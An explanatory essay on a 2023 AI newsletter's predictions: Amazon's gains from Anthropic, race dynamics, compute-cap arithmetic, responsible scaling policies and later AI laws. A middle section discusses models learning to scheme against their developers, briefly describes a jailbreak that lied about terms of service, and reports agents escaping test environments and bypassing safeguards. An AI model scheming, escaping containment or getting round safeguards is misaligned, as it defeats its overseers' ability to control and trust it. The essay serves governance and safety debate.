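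These gains have greatly increased Amazon's reported profits, because Amazon marks up the stock it owns when Anthropic sells shares to new investors at a higher price. In the first quarter of 2026, Amazon recorded $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains from Anthropic, more than half of its pre-tax profit, as Fortune (2026) reported. About $12.3 billion came from marking up its preferred stock, according to the filing quoted in Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026). None of the gains came from selling shares, and Amazon could hardly sell so large a stake quickly without lowering the price. But even if Anthropic's shares fell 90% from their offer price, Amazon's full stake would still be worth more than Amazon paid for it.

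Google and Microsoft, the two companies Mowshowitz named as likely to regret their low bids, both bought more Anthropic stock at the time of the listing, at $83 a share. Google has now invested about $33 billion, nearly twice as much as Amazon, but its $147 billion stake is worth less than Amazon's.

### The pitch deck

Anthropic had been seeking money since the spring. In April 2023, TechCrunch described the company's slides for investors, which set out a plan to raise as much as $5 billion over two years. Anthropic expected to spend $1 billion over 18 months building "Claude-Next", a model meant to be ten times as capable as the strongest AI of the day. It wrote that such models could begin to automate large parts of the economy, and predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up.

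Mowshowitz did not expect any company to meet the timetable and doubted that Amodei believed in it either, but he added that "the goal is still clear".

By the end of the 18 months, in October 2024, Anthropic had released Claude 3.5 Sonnet and given it the ability to operate a computer. There is no agreed measure of "ten times as capable", so it is impossible to say whether Anthropic met that part of the plan. But Claude was not yet automating large parts of the economy, and Mowshowitz's doubt about the dates looks justified. The plan's direction was right, though, and two years later Anthropic was earning more in a quarter than the total it had sought in the deck.

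The prediction that nobody could catch up has held up less well, since the leading companies can still overtake one another. In October 2026, Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic had struggled against OpenAI and others over the summer, and that OpenAI's Astra model was impressive. The prediction may still prove more accurate for newcomers, because few companies could match Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power, which Mowshowitz puts at roughly $800 billion.

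### A third giant in the race

Mowshowitz worried about the deal's effect on race dynamics, the pressure on rival developers to move faster and take less care because the others are moving. He thought Google had already pushed DeepMind to go faster and Microsoft had done the same to OpenAI. Amazon would be the third technology giant tied to a leading AI developer. *AI #31* gives no evidence for the first two cases, but Microsoft had released GPT-4's image reading to the public that summer, two months before OpenAI did, which is some evidence for the second.

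*Core Views on AI Safety*, an essay Anthropic published in March 2023, had already given the company's reasons for building powerful models. It argued that some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, so researchers who lack such systems can't study them. Some safety methods, such as having a model criticise its own answers, also work only with capable models. Frontier models are expensive, so this research requires a great deal of money. Anthropic acknowledged that building such models might speed up the field. It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and initially kept it for research instead of releasing it.

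This is a good argument for having a frontier model, but a weaker one for selling it as widely as possible. Investors and customers make that kind of restraint harder to keep up. When Amazon announced its second investment in November 2024, it advertised Claude 3.5 Sonnet as better than every publicly available model at carrying out coding tasks on its own. By 2026, in Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's business plan centered on using AI to build better AI, and the company expected to lose to its rivals if it failed to do so.

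Mowshowitz was right that Anthropic would end up racing, but it is harder to say how much Amazon contributed. The evidence fits pressure from competitors and computing bills at least as well as pressure from Amazon itself. Amazon has no vote, OpenAI and Google would have been racing without it, and Anthropic could probably have found another rich backer, as Google's investments suggest. The contracts that came with the money are a more convincing argument against the deal. Anthropic owes Amazon $11 billion a year whether or not it uses the computers, which gives it a strong reason to keep releasing models that people will pay for and would make a pause very expensive.

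He also found that Anthropic was unwilling to slow down alone. It would accept evaluators working inside the company, but it wanted any further restraint to apply to the whole industry.

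## The week's proposals for limiting dangerous AI

Connor Leahy, chief executive of the London AI safety company Conjecture, proposed three industry-wide restraints to the House of Lords. He wanted a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a government-built "kill switch" that could shut down AI systems already in use, and strict liability, under which developers pay for the damage their systems cause even if they took reasonable care. Mowshowitz favoured "sensible versions of all three", but he thought 10^24 was too low given that GPT-4 already existed.

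### A cap on training compute

Ideally a regulator would limit dangerous abilities directly, but nobody knows what a model can do until its developer has trained it, and by then it may be too late. A regulator can limit training compute instead, because developers can calculate it in advance and inspectors can check it by monitoring the chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt work on superintelligence, gives these reasons for limiting compute in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*.

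A simple formula gives the approximate size of a training run:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts. For every token, the computer does about six operations per parameter, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to change the parameters. The largest version of Meta's Llama 2 has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens. That took about 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, just under Leahy's cap. OpenAI has not published a figure for GPT-4, but the research group Epoch AI estimates about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or 20 times the cap.

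Labenz told Mowshowitz on The Cognitive Revolution that the proposed cap of 10^24 was basically GPT-4's level, which made the proposal sound much milder than it was. As Labenz recalled it, Leahy would ideally have deleted GPT-4 but was open to exempting existing systems. Mowshowitz thought an exemption was reasonable and would not give OpenAI a permanent lead, because others would soon learn to build something better with the same compute. He thought a cap had no chance of becoming law soon, but that people could at last discuss one without being called crazy.

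His own figure was "maybe 10 to the 26", about five times the estimate for GPT-4. He wanted the figure to fall over time until somebody knew how to contain the models above it.

A fixed cap on compute gets looser every year because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less of it. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a cap of 10^26 would have to fall to about 4.4 × 10^24 after three years (10^26 ÷ 2^4.5) to restrict the same ability.

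Other estimates put the fall at a faster rate. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimated that it was several-fold a year, and possibly tenfold or more. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looked at how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model's ability falls. Despite its title, it forecast a 20-fold fall over the next year, with a range from 2 to 200.

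| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | A 10^26 cap after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, slow end of its range (halving every 14 months) | 1.8-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| Epoch AI, main estimate (8 months) | 2.8-fold | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| Epoch AI, fast end of its range (5 months) | 5.3-fold | 6.8 × 10^23 |
| Epoch AI, later high figure | 10-fold | 1.0 × 10^23 |
| MIRI, catching up | 20-fold | 1.3 × 10^22 |

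The last row is the least certain. A reader of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* on LessWrong objected that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drive the result, and that their developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. The reader expected the rate to be close to the older estimates if those models were excluded. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three of those estimates, with halving times between six and eight months.

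Even at the eight-month rate, Mowshowitz's cap would be strict by now. If it had taken effect in September 2023, it would have fallen to 4.4 × 10^24 by September 2026. MIRI estimates that training took about 4 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Under the cap, a developer could no longer train gpt-oss-120B from scratch, let alone a frontier model.

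A cap also becomes harder to enforce as it falls. In 2024 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* that a training run of 10^26 FLOP cost about $104 million. At the same prices, a run of 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP would cost under $5 million, which many more organisations could afford. Such a run would also need fewer chips, so inspectors would be less likely to notice it.

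Two years after Leahy, MIRI nevertheless proposed another ban above 10^24. It compared the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake. Like Leahy, it would let people keep the models they already had. It added a separate limit of 10^23 on post-training, the further training that follows the main run. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) had recommended counting only the main run, which is easier to measure. MIRI's added limit gives inspectors more to check, but without it a developer could stay under the cap in the main run and make up the difference in post-training.

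### One laboratory for the most dangerous work

In *We Can Prevent AI Disaster Like We Prevented Nuclear Catastrophe*, Leahy's colleague Andrea Miotti proposed that only one international laboratory, the Multilateral AGI Consortium (MAGIC), should continue AI work above a compute threshold. MAGIC would be modelled partly on CERN, the European physics centre. It would have no competitors, and so no reason to hurry, and it would share its breakthroughs only after showing that they were safe. Private companies could continue their work below the threshold.

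Mowshowitz thought this would be the best arrangement if somebody chose the threshold wisely. He expected the hard parts to be getting enough countries to agree and running the laboratory competently. He also thought MAGIC was the best name so far.

A month later, *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) supplied the details. It set the initial ban at 10^24 FLOP and added a lower "danger threshold", above which a company would have to prove to regulators that its model was safe enough. Governments would also practise for emergencies, for example by getting OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT for a few minutes. Countries that refused to join could lose access to advanced chips.

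Miotti and Wasil admitted that nobody yet knew how to provide the proof of safety they wanted. Until somebody did, the danger threshold would in practice be a second, stricter ban. They hoped that most of the major AI powers would sign a treaty within a year of the British summit in November 2023, but no such treaty exists. Miotti was still campaigning two years later, now using the rescue of the ozone layer as his example in *The AI Ban We Need* (Miotti, 2025). In January 2026, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked the British government what plans it had to propose an international moratorium on superintelligent AI (Hansard, 2026).

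### Promises that depend on tests

On 26 September, ARC Evals, which tests models for dangerous abilities and is now called METR, published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). Under a responsible scaling policy, which companies could adopt at once, a developer commits to adding specified protections when tests show specified dangerous capabilities.

If tests show that a model could guide a would-be terrorist through making a biological weapon, the developer needs to make sure that no user can get this help and that nobody can steal the model. If it can't stop users from getting the help, it must not release the model, even to its own staff. If it can't prevent theft, it must secure the model as well as it can and stop developing similar models until its security improves. For an ability that could lead to human extinction, a policy might require an indefinite pause.

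ARC Evals hoped the policy would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought it was too early to worry. Both groups could support it without agreeing on how great the danger was, because tests would be used to determine that.

Mowshowitz objected to an illustrative graph in which protections stayed ahead of dangerous capabilities. He wrote that if the graph were accurate, "we would be in relatively good shape", but he did not believe the curves were straight lines. If danger grows exponentially, a company that adds protections at a steady pace may look safe for years and then fall behind quickly. Anthropic's first policy, published the week before, partly dealt with this by requiring new tests whenever effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods) had quadrupled. This schedule keeps up with smooth exponential growth, but it could miss a sudden jump between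 tests.

He also shared a critic's concern that such tests can demonstrate danger but not safety. If testers fail to get a model to do something harmful, the model may be incapable of it, or they may not have found the right prompt. They may also have overlooked a danger. OpenAI's refusal tests for GPT-4V, for example, covered only the kinds of request its staff had thought of.

Miotti and Wasil thought this put the burden of proof on the wrong side. In other dangerous industries, a company has to show its plans are safe before it goes ahead. They also complained that nobody could enforce a voluntary policy, and that a company could abandon its own if it decided a competitor was more dangerous. Their complaint that the policies do not make a company specify its response is less fair to ARC Evals, which listed readiness to pause among the components of a good policy.

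*RSPs are pauses done right* argued that the campaign for a pause had no coherent policy, whereas responsible scaling policies were concrete and needed public support to survive. An earlier version of ARC Evals' post, preserved in *ARC Evals responsible scaling practices*, called the policies "one of the most promising paths forward". In October, after criticism, ARC Evals added that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend them to replace regulation.

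METR defended the exception for competitors because without it, cautious companies might slow down while reckless ones raced ahead. A company that used the exception would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. The condition is demanding, but the company itself would decide when to use the exception.

Neither Miotti and Wasil nor ARC Evals had a test that could prove a model safe. Without one, Miotti and Wasil's rule would stop frontier development, while ARC Evals' rule would let it continue until a test found something bad. The choice therefore depends mostly on how likely a disaster is to happen before the tests give any warning.

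### Would models learn to scheme?

That likelihood depends partly on what training unintentionally teaches a model. Mowshowitz discussed this after describing a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its restrictions. The user had told the model that YouTube's terms of service were not binding where they lived. A model needs to understand what users want and when they might be lying to see through such tricks, and the same skills would help it deceive its developers.

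Quintin Pope, an AI researcher who doubted many of the arguments for catastrophe, had written about traits that together would equip a model well for scheming, which means hiding its real aims from its developers while pursuing them. These traits included the model's awareness of its own situation, an understanding of the training process, an adversarial attitude to users and coherent aims of its own. Pope did not expect ordinary training to produce such traits unless developers sought them.

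Mowshowitz thought Pope was "spot on" about what was at stake. If the traits tend to arise in training and resist attempts to remove them, humanity is in serious trouble. If they are unusual or easy to prevent, the problem is still very hard but more manageable. Mowshowitz was "pretty sure" the first was true. He argued that developers train a model to achieve things, and a model that understands enough about the world will use that understanding to achieve them, including what it knows about the people who judge its work. The model doesn't have to be hostile or be trained specifically to behave this way. He called Pope unusually serious but found his arguments unconvincing.

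Recent incidents give some support to Mowshowitz's account of models that take whatever route leads to the goal. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that AI agents had broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards, which developers presumably did not want.

The incidents do not settle the dispute, because an agent can get round a safeguard without having a lasting aim of its own or a plan to deceive its developers. The list also does not show how common such incidents are. If they are rare, Pope could reply that developers can prevent most of them. To settle the dispute, researchers would need to know how often agents get round safeguards, and why.

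### Open source and the bomb

Ben Horowitz, a co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that open source was the safest way to develop AI. He compared AI to nuclear weapons, which the United States used when it was the only country that had them. He argued that fear of retaliation kept anyone from using them once several countries had them.

Mowshowitz replied that he agreed, writing that open source was about as good for safety as letting everyone who wanted a nuclear weapon have one.

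As the joke implies, the comparison is flawed. Deterrence works between a small number of governments that can identify an attacker and strike back. Anyone can download an open model, including people who have nothing to lose or can't be traced. Treaties and inspections have also helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons, and Miotti used that history to argue for MAGIC. Horowitz's argument would have been better if he had focused on the danger of one company or government controlling the strongest AI.

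Some opponents of limits feared that enforcement would require an authoritarian state. Mowshowitz thought this concern was legitimate but "massively overblown", because every law depends on some monitoring and, ultimately, force. He expected worse repression if everyone had powerful AI and governments then saw the results.

Open models, which anyone can download, make every other proposal harder to carry out. A kill switch, for example, cannot recall copies that people already have. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned that Chinese developers increasingly produce open models, which are easy to adopt and difficult to control after release.

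### The summit and the pause letter

The British government, which was preparing the first global summit on AI safety, announced introductory workshops and question sessions that week. The summit would focus on frontier AI and its misuse. Mowshowitz noted a Guardian report that officials feared someone might use AI to create weapons that escaped human control. He did not think this was the central danger, but he was glad they were worried. He thought national security officials mostly could not imagine a non-human adversary.

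Leahy was among the hundred or so people due to attend the summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, according to London Futurists' *The shocking problem of superintelligence, with Connor Leahy*. At the summit, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that acknowledged AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but did not limit training. The summit therefore failed by the standard of Miotti and Wasil, who had said in advance that an adequate summit would at least agree in principle to limit the scaling of AI.

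In March 2023 an open letter asked AI developers to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 27,000 people signed it, but the leading companies carried on. The six months had just ended when Mowshowitz linked to a review of the letter. He agreed with the letter's organisers that it had led to much more talk about the dangers, and he wanted action to follow.

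### What became law

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, the same figure Mowshowitz had suggested for a ban. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes the order as one of several government efforts to use compute thresholds. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Under the Act's timetable, these duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. Clark predicted in 2024 that the threshold would cover more companies than regulators expected, since a training run of that size cost only about $10 million.

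Several American states have turned the published part of responsible scaling policies into law:

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main duties of large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
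| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 |

The Paypers compared the three laws in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), and the law firm Morrison Foerster described the audits in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). California's law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and its strictest duties apply to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Voluntary policies gave lawmakers something to build on, as ARC Evals had hoped. But the three laws let developers decide how much risk is too much, and neither these laws nor the AI Act forbids a training run because of its size.

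Britain, where Leahy made his case, has done less. Miotti's campaign group ControlAI worked with the Labour MP Alex Sobel on an amendment that would let a minister order data centres to shut down in an emergency, as it explains in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. The government rejected the idea in September 2026, saying that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off", as Lloyd (2026) reported in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue AI*. According to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), the government reasoned that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the model remained available elsewhere. Because a switch could still help if an attack ran on British computers, this is a better argument against relying on a national switch than against having one.

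Two months later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took a different view and found that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. It listed ten gaps, including the lack of any power to halt deployment and inadequate liability rules. Filling those two gaps would meet two of the three requests Leahy had made in 2023. The committee also called for evidence on how Britain could use its 2027 G20 presidency to secure a global convention on AI safety.
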